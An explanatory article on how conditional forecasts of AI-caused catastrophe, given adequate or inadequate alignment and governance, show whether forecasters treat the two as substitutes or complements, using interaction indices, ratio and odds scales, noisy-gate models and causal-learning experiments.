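# Do forecasters treat AI alignment and AI governance as substitutes or complements?

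## What is a forecaster asked about alignment, governance and catastrophe?

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could wipe out humanity within this century, while others consider that very unlikely. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how people make predictions, has asked people in both camps for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. People who worry about AI usually hope for protection from technical work that makes AI systems behave as intended, and from rules or institutions that keep dangerous systems in check. One forecaster may believe that good engineering would suffice even in a badly governed world, while another believes it would help little there, yet both might answer "10%". To tell them apart, an interviewer has to ask about the catastrophe several times, under different assumptions about the engineering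 and the rules.

### The terms

Alignment means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly more widely, as an AI system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and notes that these humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Forecasters also need a threshold for adequate alignment, which here is that AI systems do not seek power against human wishes. Adequate alignment does not rule out misuse, since a system that helps a terrorist is doing what its user intends.

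Governance is what companies, governments and international bodies do to limit AI risk. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of alignment research, equates it with creating and enforcing rules, but here it also includes a company's voluntary decision to hold back a model. Governance is adequate when it is enough to stop or contain dangerous systems, which is a demanding standard. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, propose one way to meet this standard. Their "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development around the world. They would eventually use it to impose a moratorium until researchers have justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk.

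The institute's studies define catastrophe differently. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) asked about extinction, defined as a fall in the human population below 5,000 at any time before 2100 with AI as a proximate cause. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked about existential catastrophe, which includes both extinction and "unrecoverable collapse", in which the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. A disaster that killed half of humanity would meet neither definition if the survivors recovered, so a low forecast does not mean that the forecaster expects AI to go well.

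### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome, assuming that some other event has happened. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, learning that a person has had a vaccine halves your estimate of their chance of catching the disease. Dividing the conditional forecast by the overall forecast gives the relative risk, here 0.5. A relative risk of 2 would mean that the condition doubles the estimated risk. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series of questions on a public forecasting site, visitors forecast AI-caused extinction twice, once assuming that a given warning sign appears and once assuming that it does not.

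The forecaster reports what they would believe about the outcome if they learned that the event had happened. The event need not cause the outcome, and McCaslin and colleagues did not require their interviewees to name causes. If governments turned out to have built strict controls on AI, for example, a forecaster might be reassured, or might infer that AI had become frightening enough to make governments act.

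To be consistent, a forecaster's conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition, must add up to their overall forecast. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a worried forecaster who puts the overall risk at 25%. This person thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening, and would put the risk at 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it did not. The weighted sum matches the overall forecast, since 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

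### The skeptics and the concerned experts

Two groups made the forecasts in these studies. The skeptics are mostly superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accuracy on short-term questions). They put the probability of extinction or existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 1% or less. The concerned experts have professional experience with AI risk and typically put it at 10% or more.

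Rosenberg and colleagues had 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants debate for two months in April and May 2023. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. At the end, the skeptics' median forecast was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed eight superforecasters and 11 experts for their main results. All eight superforecasters had taken part in the 2023 debate, and the experts came from its list of candidates, so agreement between the two studies is weaker confirmation than it would be with independent samples.

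The word "skeptic" can also mislead, because many in that group described themselves as worried about AI, and one called a 1% risk high. The groups differ in profession as well as opinion, so McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether a given contrast came from views about AI, forecasting skill or training.

### Four situations, four forecasts

If alignment and governance can each be adequate or inadequate, a forecaster can give a conditional forecast of catastrophe for each of the four combinations, which form a two-by-two table. The forecasts are labelled r11, r10, r01 and r00, where the first digit stands for alignment, the second stands for governance, 1 means adequate and 0 means inadequate.

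| | Governance adequate | Governance inadequate |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment adequate** | r11 (both) | r10 (alignment only) |
| **Alignment inadequate** | r01 (governance only) | r00 (neither) |

In cell r10, AI systems do what their users want, but nobody effectively controls who the users are or what they want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that this world is still dangerous, because people could use aligned artificial general intelligence (AI that matches humans across most kinds of thinking) to cause a catastrophe. In r01, nobody knows how to align powerful systems, but nobody is free to build or release them either. Barnett and Scher favor a moratorium that would produce such a world, and they rate the risk of losing control of AI there as low.

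A forecaster can put r11 above zero and r00 well below 100%. Well-aligned and well-governed AI could still play a part in a war between great powers. With both protections missing, a forecaster might still think humanity would most likely survive, for instance because killing everyone would be hard even for a very capable AI. Rosenberg and colleagues found that their two groups disagreed on this point.

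Neither study asked its participants for these four numbers. McCaslin and colleagues did use the same arithmetic on a larger scale, with combinations of other events. They had superforecasters judge how likely each combination was and how likely extinction would be in each, and then showed them the overall forecast that their answers implied. For the two-by-two table the calculation is

overall forecast = w11 × r11 + w10 × r10 + w01 × r01 + w00 × r00,

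where each w is the probability the forecaster assigns to that situation, and the four w's sum to 100%. Here are three invented forecasters who agree on how likely each situation is.

| Situation | Likelihood | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Forecaster C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both adequate (r11) | 40% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Alignment only (r10) | 20% | 2% | 16% | 10% |
| Governance only (r01) | 20% | 2% | 16% | 10% |
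| Neither (r00) | 20% | 44% | 16% | 10% |
| **Overall forecast** | | **10%** | **10%** | **10%** |

For A, the sum is 0.4 × 1% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.2 × 2% + 0.2 × 44% = 10%. B and C also reach 10%, but from quite different beliefs, so a survey of only the overall figure would show all three agreeing.

A's overall forecast depends as much on how likely each of the four situations is as on the conditional answers. If A put 90% on both protections holding, 4% on each of the mixed situations and 2% on neither holding, the overall forecast would drop to about 2%, even if the four conditional answers stayed the same. Forecasters can therefore give very different overall forecasts while agreeing about how alignment and governance work together.

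The likelihoods also can't be calculated just by multiplying the separate probabilities for alignment and governance. All three forecasters give alignment and governance each a 60% chance of being adequate. If the two were independent, the chance that both are inadequate would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The table has 20% because these forecasters expect the two to fail together somewhat more often than they would if independent, as might happen if a rushed race between companies damaged both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) raises the same issue about alignment techniques, because the value of having several depends on whether they share weaknesses.

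Asking about one factor at a time does not replace the four answers. If an interviewer asks B for the risk supposing only that alignment is adequate, B has to average over good and bad governance. B's answer, 6%, combines a 1% risk under good governance with a 16% risk under bad governance.

### The candidate rules

A forecaster's combination rule is how their risk estimate depends jointly on alignment and governance. Forecaster A believes that either is enough, so risk is high only when both are inadequate. For A, alignment and governance are substitutes, meaning that each reduces risk less when the other is already adequate. Forecaster B believes that both are needed, so risk barely falls until both are adequate. For B, they are complements, meaning that each reduces risk more when the other is already adequate. A and B are extreme cases, and a real forecaster could fall anywhere between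 them.

The effect of governance might also have a threshold. For example, risk might barely change as governance improves from poor to middling, then fall sharply once inspectors can shut down a data center. Four answers alone cannot establish this, because "adequate" and "inadequate" are only two points on a scale and the drop could lie anywhere between them.

Forecaster C gives nearly the same risk in all four cells because, in C's view, something else decides the outcome, perhaps whether AI ever acquires the physical means to kill everyone. This flat rule is the null case, the pattern to exclude before concluding that a forecaster has any view about how alignment and governance combine.

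Readers are often confused because "either" becomes "both", and vice versa, when a claim about safety is restated in terms of catastrophe. If either alignment or governance is enough for safety, catastrophe requires both to fail, just as a bicycle with two good brakes runs away only if both brakes fail. If safety requires both, one failure is enough for catastrophe, as with a chain of two links. So a forecaster who says "it would take a failure of alignment and a failure of governance to kill us" believes that either one is enough for safety, despite using the word "and".

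Writing about AI safety can seem to support both the either-is-enough rule and the claim that both are needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) organizes its research agenda around defense in depth, the engineering practice of adding layers of protection so that safety survives the failure of some of them. That is close to the either-is-enough rule. The paper also says that better methods alone are not enough without stronger incentives and accountability, which sounds like the claim that both are needed. The two statements are compatible, because the paper's reason for wanting accountability is that developers often fail to adopt safety methods that already exist. In the terms of the table, governance then makes adequate alignment more likely, but this leaves open how dangerous each of the four situations would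 be.

### Why the rule matters

The rule affects where money and talent should go. In A's table, when both protections are inadequate, making either one adequate cuts the risk from 44% to 2%, and making the other adequate as well cuts it only to 1%. Because the two are such close substitutes, a funder who shares A's estimates can back whichever is cheaper to fix and largely leave the other alone.

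For a funder who accepts B's table, fixing only one factor leaves the risk at 16%, while fixing both lowers it to 1%. If governance is already adequate, more spending on it is wasted, and the whole 15-point reduction depends on fixing alignment. When the two factors are complements, effort should go to the weaker one, even if the stronger one is easier to improve. A funder who agrees with C should spend the money on something else.

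## What pattern does each combination rule leave in the four answers?

A funder can tell from the four conditional forecasts alone whether a forecaster treats alignment and governance as substitutes. The funder subtracts to find how much good governance lowers risk when alignment is inadequate and how much it lowers risk when alignment is adequate, then compares the two reductions.

### The interaction index

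When alignment is inadequate, making governance adequate lowers risk from r00 to r01. When alignment is adequate, it lowers risk from r10 to r11. The difference between these two reductions is the interaction index:

I = (r00 − r01) − (r10 − r11) = r11 − r10 − r01 + r00

If I is positive, governance reduces risk more when alignment is inadequate, so the two are substitutes. If I is negative, governance reduces risk more when alignment is adequate, so they are complements. Starting from alignment instead of governance gives the same four terms, and therefore the same I.

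For Forecaster A in the previous section, governance cuts the risk by 42 points without alignment (from 44% to 2%) and by 1 point with it (from 2% to 1%), so I = +41. For B, the two reductions are 0 and 15 points, so I = −15. For C, both reductions are 0, so I = 0.

Epidemiologists call this formula the interaction contrast. *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* derives it in the same way, as a difference between two risk differences. Epidemiologists usually write 1 for the presence of a hazard, whereas the two-by-two table uses 1 for the presence of a protection, but switching both labels leaves I unchanged. If two hazards do more harm together than the sum of their separate harms, removing either one removes the extra harm, so the two removals are substitutes.

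Economists define complements through supermodularity. A function f of two on-or-off factors is supermodular if f(both) + f(neither) is at least f(first only) + f(second only) (Yildiz, 2024, *Supermodularity*, lecture notes). Economists apply this to things people want more of, such as output. The equivalent here is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, 1 − r, and substituting it for f gives r11 + r00 ≤ r10 + r01, or I ≤ 0. The economists' definition of complements therefore matches the one used here.

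Computer scientists use the term additive synergy for the same comparison. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) defines "positive additive synergy" by an inequality that, for catastrophe, amounts to I ≥ 0. Because the outcome is the catastrophe, positive synergy between two protections means that they partly duplicate each other, even though the word "synergy" might suggest complements.

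### Six patterns

In the invented examples below, every forecaster puts the risk at 40% when both protections are inadequate.

| Rule | Neither (r00) | Alignment only (r10) | Governance only (r01) | Both (r11) | I, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 40% | 2% | 2% | 2% | +38 |
| Independent proportional cuts | 40% | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | +22.5 |
| Additive | 40% | 21% | 21% | 2% | 0 |
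| Flat | 40% | 39% | 39% | 38% | 0 |
| Two separate sources | 40% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 0% | about −5 |
| Both needed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 2% | −38 |

Under the either-is-enough rule, the first protection added removes 38 points of risk and the second removes nothing. Under the both-needed rule, risk falls only when the second protection is added, again by 38 points. Under the additive rule, each protection removes 19 points whether or not the other is in place.

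Under independent proportional cuts, each protection reduces the risk to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Governance then lowers the risk by 30 points without alignment but by only 7.5 points with it, because less risk remains to cut. The index is well above zero even though this forecaster may think the two protections work independently. A positive index alone therefore does not show that someone thinks either protection is enough. Comparing ratios instead would show no interaction in this row.

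The row for two separate sources describes someone who expects catastrophe to come either from AI systems that seize power or from people who misuse obedient ones. In this forecaster's view, alignment removes only the first danger and governance only the second. Each danger has a 22.5% chance of causing catastrophe if nothing prevents it. The combined risk is 40% rather than 45% because adding the two chances would count futures with both catastrophes twice. The index is minus the chance of that overlap, −(0.225 × 0.225), or about −5 points. If each danger had a 2% chance instead, the index would be −0.04 points, too small to distinguish this forecaster from an additive one.

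An index of zero can mean several things. The additive and flat forecasters both have I = 0, though the first thinks the two protections together remove 38 points of risk and the second thinks they remove 2. Someone who believes that only governance matters, and answers 40%, 40%, 2% and 2% in the order of the table, also has an index of zero. The index therefore has to be read alongside the total drop from r00 to r11. As long as neither protection ever raises the risk, I cannot exceed that drop in either direction, so a skeptic who puts the risk at 0.5% even when both protections are inadequate cannot have an index larger than half a point.

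### Noisy gates

Researchers who build Bayesian networks (diagrams of variables linked by conditional probabilities) often have to ask experts for tables like this one. A table for n on-or-off causes has 2ⁿ cells, so researchers look for rules that fill it from a few numbers. The most common rule is the noisy-OR gate, which *Causal Independence for Knowledge Acquisition and Inference* (2013) traces to work by Good in 1961.

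An ordinary OR gate is on whenever at least one of its inputs is on. In the noisy version, as Srinivas (2013) explains in *A Generalization of the Noisy-Or Model*, each input reaches the gate along a line that has a fixed probability of failing and blocking the signal. Suppose the inputs are inadequate alignment and inadequate governance, and the output is catastrophe. If each line lets its signal through 22.5% of the time, the gate produces the row for two separate sources.

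Catastrophe might also have causes that the model leaves out. Henrion (2013), in *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network*, allows for these with a background probability, which modelers call a leak. In the notation of the two-by-two table, Henrion's formula becomes

r00 = 1 − (1 − r10) × (1 − r01) / (1 − r11).

This formula predicts the fourth answer from the other three, but it fails for both forecasters because neither is thinking of two independent dangers. From Forecaster B's answers of 16%, 16% and 1%, it predicts a risk of about 29% when both protections are inadequate. B said 16%, because B thinks the second failure adds no risk to the first. From A's answers of 2%, 2% and 1%, it predicts about 3%, but A said 44%.

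B's answers don't fit a noisy-OR gate because that gate has separate noise on each input. They make more sense if the uncertainty comes after the gate. Perhaps any single failure leaves humanity exposed, and one further fact, such as whether AI systems can physically kill everyone, then decides the outcome in either case.

The noisy-AND gate represents the belief that catastrophe requires both failures, and it has two versions. One uses Srinivas's construction, which works with any function, so a modeler can keep the unreliable lines and replace the OR gate with an AND gate. Catastrophe then happens only if both failures are present and both signals get through. With a 2% background risk, this version can produce the either-is-enough row.

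*Intelligent tutoring systems by Bayesian nets with noisy gates* (2024) uses a different noisy-AND gate, in which a failure that is present always counts and a failure that is absent sometimes counts anyway, as if a protection had been in place but had not worked. If each protection lets the danger through a quarter of the time, and a leak caps the risk at 40%, the answers are 40% with neither protection, 10% with each one alone, and 2.5% with both. This is the same pattern that independent proportional cuts produce. Both versions of noisy-AND give a positive index, but they reflect different beliefs about how reliable the protections are.

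Henrion also compared the noisy-OR formula with a real expert's answers. A plant pathologist with ten years' experience advising orchardists estimated how likely an apple tree was to grow late in the season, which makes it vulnerable to cold. The estimates were 10% with no known cause, 60% after a warm fall, 80% after late pruning and 90% after both. The interaction index for these answers is −40 points, and the noisy-OR formula predicts 91% for the last one from the other three. For another symptom, where the full table needed 18 numbers, a noisy-OR rule built from five of them came within 15 percentage points of every estimate the expert gave.

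That is only one expert on one subject, but it shows that a person's conditional forecasts can follow a simple rule closely. Henrion could save effort by asking for some of the numbers and calculating the rest, but an interviewer who did that with AI forecasters would be assuming the combination rule that the interview is meant to discover.

### Different beliefs behind the same four numbers

Even all four answers leave some of a forecaster's beliefs open. Imagine sorting every possible future by what it would take to prevent catastrophe. In some futures either protection would be enough, and in others only the two together would work. There are also futures that only alignment could save, futures that only governance could save, futures that nothing could save and futures that were never in danger. Assume that neither protection ever causes a catastrophe. When the shares of these futures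 are added up for each cell and put into the formula for I, everything cancels except

I = (share of futures where either is enough) − (share of futures where both are needed).

Medical statisticians use one half of this result. *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors Using Relative Risk Reduction* shows that if I, calculated for deaths, is negative, there must be some patients who would survive only if they received both of two treatments. This assumes that neither treatment ever harms anyone and that nothing confounds the comparison. For a forecaster, a negative I likewise implies that both protections are needed in some possible futures. The no-harm assumption could fail for AI if, for example, a government used strict controls to concentrate dangerous systems in its own hands.

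Since the index is the difference between two shares, two large shares can cancel out. The additive answers of 40%, 21%, 21% and 2% fit someone who thinks that 19% of futures need alignment specifically and another 19% need governance specifically. They also fit someone who thinks that either protection would be enough in 19% of futures and that another 19% need both. These two people give identical answers even though they disagree about nearly every dangerous future. An interviewer could tell them apart by asking how often, in the futures where both protections held and humanity survived, one of them alone would have been enough.

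### How people learn causal rules

Psychologists have tested whether people can tell from evidence if causes act separately or only in combination. They call a rule disjunctive if one cause is enough to produce the effect and conjunctive if the effect requires several causes together. Lucas and Griffiths reported a series of these experiments in *Learning the form of causal relationships using hierarchical Bayesian models* (2010), and Lucas's doctoral thesis, *Acquired abstract knowledge in causal induction* (2010), describes them in detail.

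In the first experiment, 57 undergraduates at Berkeley watched an experimenter put blocks on a box that sometimes lit up and played music. Some of the blocks were "blickets", which had a hidden property that could set off the box. One group saw a block set off the box by itself, while another saw the box respond only when two particular blocks were on it together. A third group saw evidence that any one blicket could set off the box, but not every time. The experimenter told everyone which of these first blocks were blickets.

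All three groups then saw the same evidence about three new blocks, D, E and F. D alone failed to set off the box in three tries, and E alone failed in one. D and F together set it off twice. If one blicket is enough, D is probably not a blicket, since it failed alone, and F must have set off the box. If the box needs two blickets, D would fail alone whether or not it was a blicket, and both D and F must be blickets.

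The students who had seen the conjunctive box rated D as more likely than not to be a blicket, and much higher than did those who had seen the reliable disjunctive box. When the students wrote down how they thought the box worked, 12 of the 13 interpretable explanations from the conjunctive group described a conjunctive rule, compared with 3 of 16 from the reliable disjunctive group. Two standard theories of causal judgment, one additive and one based on noisy-OR, each assume a single rule for all situations, so neither could predict this difference.

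In a second experiment, 102 students had to work out which of the first blocks were blickets. The effect was smaller, but the conjunctive group again rated D higher than the disjunctive group did. People can therefore learn a combination rule from a few observations and apply it to new objects, even when they also have to work out which objects are causes.

Adults, however, start out favoring the disjunctive rule. Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues ran a simpler version with preschool children and undergraduates in *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults*. In their second experiment, after conjunctive training, 92% of the 25 children called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the 28 adults. When asked to turn on the machine, 21 of the children used several blocks at once, while 18 of the adults used only one. Both age groups did well when the rule was disjunctive.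 According to the review *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, the researchers found the same pattern among low-income families in Peru and the United States.

If adults also lean toward disjunctive rules when they think about AI, their answers could depend heavily on how the question is worded. Someone asked what causes catastrophe would tend to assume that either failure is enough, so survival requires both protections and they are complements. If asked what causes survival, the same person would tend to assume that either protection is enough, which makes them substitutes.

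Students guessing about a toy differ greatly from superforecasters who have debated AI risk for two months. The students could also watch the box respond, whereas nobody has seen the four situations play out. The experiments are still a good reason to ask some forecasters for the chance of catastrophe in each situation and others for the chance of survival, and to check that the answers match.

### Why four answers cannot reveal a threshold

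*Actively Learning to Learn Causal Relationships*, a later study with the same kind of machine, describes disjunctive and conjunctive rules as thresholds of one and two blickets. The two-by-two table reveals this kind of threshold because it shows whether risk falls after the first protection or only after the second. A threshold can also mean a point where risk drops suddenly as governance improves, which the table cannot reveal.

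Suppose governance has a score from 0 to 10, where 2 is inadequate and 8 is adequate, and alignment stays fixed. A forecaster puts the risk at 40% for a score of 2 and at 2% for a score of 8. Between those scores, the risk might fall steadily, by a little over 6 percentage points for each point of governance, or it might stay at 40% up to some score and then drop straight to 2%.

| Governance score | Steady slope | Early step | Late step |
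|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (inadequate) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 (middling) | 21% | 2% | 40% |
| 8 (adequate) | 2% | 2% | 2% |

All three columns agree at the two governance levels in the two-by-two table. Any other pair of answers would also fit both a straight line and a step. Adding the other state of alignment does not help, because it supplies only two points on a second curve. An interviewer has to ask about at least three levels of governance to tell a slope from a step.

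Three levels may still not show whether the drop is gradual or sudden. If the forecaster answers 40% for middling governance, the drop comes somewhere between 5 and 8, but it could be gradual within that range. The numbers on the scale are also arbitrary. If "middling" governance is described as nearly as good as "adequate", a steady decline will look like an early step, so each level needs a concrete description. Henrion did this for the apple trees, defining permanent damage as a 60% loss of fruit in the current year and 15% in every later year.

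Adding levels means asking more questions, since three levels of governance and two of alignment make six cells, and three levels of each make nine. Psychologists have faced a similar limit. In *A rational model of causal inference with continuous causes*, Griffiths and James (2011) argue that models built for two-by-two tables are severely limited because so many real causes vary by degree.

A hidden threshold can also make the four answers misleading. Suppose a forecaster thinks risk falls only when governance reaches 9. If the question defines "adequate" governance as 8, the forecaster will give the same answers with and without adequate governance, and will seem to think governance is useless.

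The index can change sign depending on what score counts as adequate. Suppose a forecaster scores alignment and governance out of 10 and thinks the risk is 2% if the scores add up to at least 10, and 40% otherwise. An inadequate factor scores 2. If an adequate factor scores 8, one adequate factor brings the total to 10, so the answers are 40%, 2%, 2% and 2%, and I = +38. If an adequate factor scores 6, one brings the total only to 8, while two bring it to 12, so the answers are 40%, 40%, 40% and 2%, and I = −38.

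This forecaster's views stay the same, but the two factors look like substitutes under a demanding definition of "adequate" and like complements under a lenient one. Requiring governance to be "enough to stop or contain dangerous systems" comes close to assuming that r01 is low. Two interviewers who define "adequate" differently could therefore report opposite combination rules for the same person.

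## Why can percentage points and ratios give opposite verdicts?

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if alignment and governance are both inadequate, 20% if only one is adequate, and 8% if both are. Adequate governance lowers the risk by 20 percentage points when alignment is inadequate, but by only 12 points when alignment is adequate. The interaction index is +8, so the two are substitutes when measured in percentage points. In proportional terms, adequate governance cuts the risk by 50% when alignment is inadequate and by 60% when alignment is adequate, which makes the two complements.

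### The ratio and odds indices

The ratio index compares the two proportional cuts:

R = (r00 / r01) / (r10 / r11) = (r11 × r00) / (r10 × r01)

If R is above 1, governance cuts risk by a larger proportion when alignment is inadequate, so the two are substitutes. If R is below 1, they are complements. If R is exactly 1, governance cuts risk by the same proportion whether or not alignment is adequate.

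Another version uses odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A risk of 20% is odds of 20/80, or 0.25. Replacing each risk in R with its odds gives the odds index, which has the same cutoff of 1.

| Scale | Governance without alignment | Governance with alignment | Index | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | cuts risk by 20 points | cuts risk by 12 points | I = +8 | Substitutes |
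| Ratios | cuts risk by 50% | cuts risk by 60% | R = 0.8 | Complements |
| Odds | divides odds by 2.67 | divides odds by 2.88 | 0.93 | Complements, barely |

If each protection lowers the risk, a forecaster can treat the two as substitutes in points and complements in ratios, but not the reverse. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that if two hazards together multiply risk by at least the product of their separate multipliers, they also add more risk than the sum of their separate increases. In the two-by-two table, I must therefore be positive whenever R is 1 or more. With the first three answers fixed at 40%, 20% and 20%, any r11 between 0 and 10% produces the same disagreement as in this example.

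The verdicts can also differ in real data. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses lung cancer figures from a 1986 study. The risk was 0.11% for nonsmokers not exposed to asbestos, 0.67% for exposed nonsmokers, 0.95% for unexposed smokers and 4.5% for exposed smokers. Removing asbestos lowers the risk by more percentage points for smokers (3.55) than for nonsmokers (0.56), but it divides nonsmokers' risk by 6.1 and smokers' risk by only 4.7. Not smoking and avoiding asbestos are therefore substitutes in points, but complements in ratios (R is 0.78) and in odds (the odds index is 0.80).

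### Counting catastrophes or survivals

The ratio verdict also depends on whether the forecaster measures the chance of catastrophe or the chance of avoiding it. For the forecaster with the 40% risk, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 60% with neither protection, 80% with one and 92% with both. Governance multiplies that chance by 1.33 without alignment but by only 1.15 with it, so by this ratio the two are substitutes again. *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021) describes the same kind of reversal and explains that points and odds avoid it because counting the opposite outcome only changes the sign of a difference in risk and inverts an odds ratio.

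In 1958, Mindel Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, proposed a rule for choosing: take the ratio of death rates when a treatment reduces the risk of death, and the ratio of survival rates when it increases that risk. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives a causal argument for her rule. If a drug prevents a disease in everyone who has a certain trait, and the trait is equally common among high-risk and low-risk patients, the drug prevents the same proportion of cases in both groups, even though it prevents more cases where the risk is higher. The argument assumes that the drug never causes the disease.

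Alignment and governance are both meant to reduce risk, so ratios of catastrophe probabilities are preferable under Sheps's rule. R is then 1 if governance would prevent the same share of otherwise catastrophic futures with or without alignment.

### Floors and ceilings

The choice of scale matters most when comparing skeptics with concerned experts, because their forecasts differ so much. Suppose a concerned expert takes for granted that AI could kill everyone, and answers 40%, 20%, 20% and 8%. A skeptic agrees about how the protections combine, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that AI could ever kill everyone. The skeptic's answers are therefore one hundredth as large: 0.4%, 0.2%, 0.2% and 0.08%. R is 0.8 for both, but I is +8 points for the expert and +0.08 for the skeptic. A researcher who compared the camps only in points would wrongly conclude that they disagree sharply about how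 the protections combine.

McCaslin and colleagues met a similar problem when they measured how much a forecaster would learn from the answer to a question. Someone who starts at one in a million expects to learn very little from almost any answer, so they divided each score by the highest score possible for that person. Dividing the interaction index I by the total drop in risk, r00 − r11, makes a similar correction. VanderWeele and Knol use this method to find the share of a joint effect that comes from interaction. The result runs from −100% when both protections are strictly necessary to +100% when either is enough, and here it is 25% for both the skeptic and the expert. It always has the same sign as I, so it can't settle a disagreement between points and ratios.

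Ratios have a different problem when the risk is already high, because no risk can exceed 100%. Imagine an expert who puts the risk at 20% with both protections and 70% with either one alone. Losing the first protection multiplies the risk by 3.5, but losing the second can multiply it by at most 1.43. R therefore cannot rise above 0.41, whatever the expert believes about a world with neither protection. A skeptic who gives 0.02%, 0.07% and 0.07% for the same three cases is far below 100%, and a fourth answer of 0.5% would make R about 2.

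Odds have no such ceiling. If the expert's fourth answer is 97%, R is 0.40 but the odds index is about 1.5, so the factors are complements in ratios and substitutes in odds. The ceiling on probabilities also makes it risky to apply one camp's relative risk to the other. Huitfeldt (2022) points out in *Mindel C. Sheps* that multiplying a risk by a fixed ratio can give an impossible probability. A relative risk of 2 is possible for a skeptic, but it would take an expert from 70% to 140%.

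The next table shows three invented forecasters. All three believe that either protection divides the odds of catastrophe by four, whether or not the other is in place. They differ only in how likely they think catastrophe is with neither protection.

| Neither | One | Both | I, in points | R | Odds index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.0063% | +0.06 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 70% | 37% | 13% | +9 | 0.66 | 1 |
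| 90% | 69% | 36% | −12 | 0.68 | 1 |

The second and third forecasters get opposite verdicts in percentage points. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of social networks, calls such interactions "mechanical". They arise because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 100%, even if a forecaster doesn't believe that one factor changes how the other works.

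R is also sensitive to rounding when forecasts are very low. If a skeptic answers 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.05% and 0.02%, R is 0.8, which indicates complements. Changing the last answer to 0.03% raises R to 1.2, which indicates substitutes. Few people can reliably tell a 0.02% risk from a 0.03% risk.

### Interactions that vanish when the scale changes

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses an example from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus about a 100-kilometer drive. Speeding up from 40 to 50 kilometers an hour saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 saves only about 14. Both increases are 10 kilometers an hour, so whether the starting speed makes a difference depends on whether you measure the change in speed or the time saved.

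Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, applied the point to memory. In his invented experiment, people try to recall something after 5 or 20 seconds, under two sets of conditions, and their chance of a correct answer falls further under one set. Whether they also forget faster under that set depends on how the quality of a memory relates to the chance of recalling it. Loftus drew four possible curves for this relationship. With two of them, people did forget faster under that set, but with another the difference disappeared, and with the last it reversed. The same problem arises when a researcher uses forecasts to infer how dangerous someone feels a situation to be, because nobody knows how that feeling translates into a stated probability.

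Many researchers overlook the problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, a questionnaire that included an interaction of this kind, and only four recognized it. They also examined 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging* and classified only four as certain to hold on any scale.

The only verdicts that hold on every scale come from crossovers, in which a factor helps in one situation and harms in another. Suppose governance lowers the risk from 40% to 20% when alignment is inadequate, but raises it from 5% to 8% when alignment is adequate, perhaps because a government can abuse obedient AI. Any scale that ranks larger risks above smaller ones will show a fall in the first case and a rise in the second, so the two are substitutes on every such scale. VanderWeele and Knol give a medical example, a trial in which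 young breast cancer patients with low progesterone receptor levels did better without the drug tamoxifen while all other groups did better with it. Geneticists apply the same test to genes whose effects change direction between environments, as *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* explains.

The pure either-is-enough and both-needed patterns also stay the same when the scale changes, because rescaling cannot make equal risks unequal. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such patterns "borderline nonremovable" because they depend on exact equality, which is hard to establish near a floor or ceiling. For example, a skeptic who enters 0.1% in three cells might be rounding three different beliefs to the same number.

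Forecaster A's answers of 44%, 2%, 2% and 1% almost fit the pure either-is-enough pattern. I is +41, R is 11 and the odds index is about 19, so A treats the factors as substitutes on every scale a researcher is likely to use. The interaction would vanish only on a scale that stretched the gap between 1% and 2% to match the gap between 2% and 44%.

The verdict on less extreme answers is much more likely to change with the scale, and so is a finding of no interaction. For example, the additive forecaster who answered 40%, 21%, 21% and 2% has an I of zero and an R of 0.18. VanderWeele and Knol note that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one scale. Reporting that a forecaster "sees an interaction" therefore means little without naming the scale. Accepting only crossovers would be too strict, however. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) observes that researchers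 would then have to ignore everything except a reversal of effect. They could not classify anyone who thinks that both protections always help at least a little.

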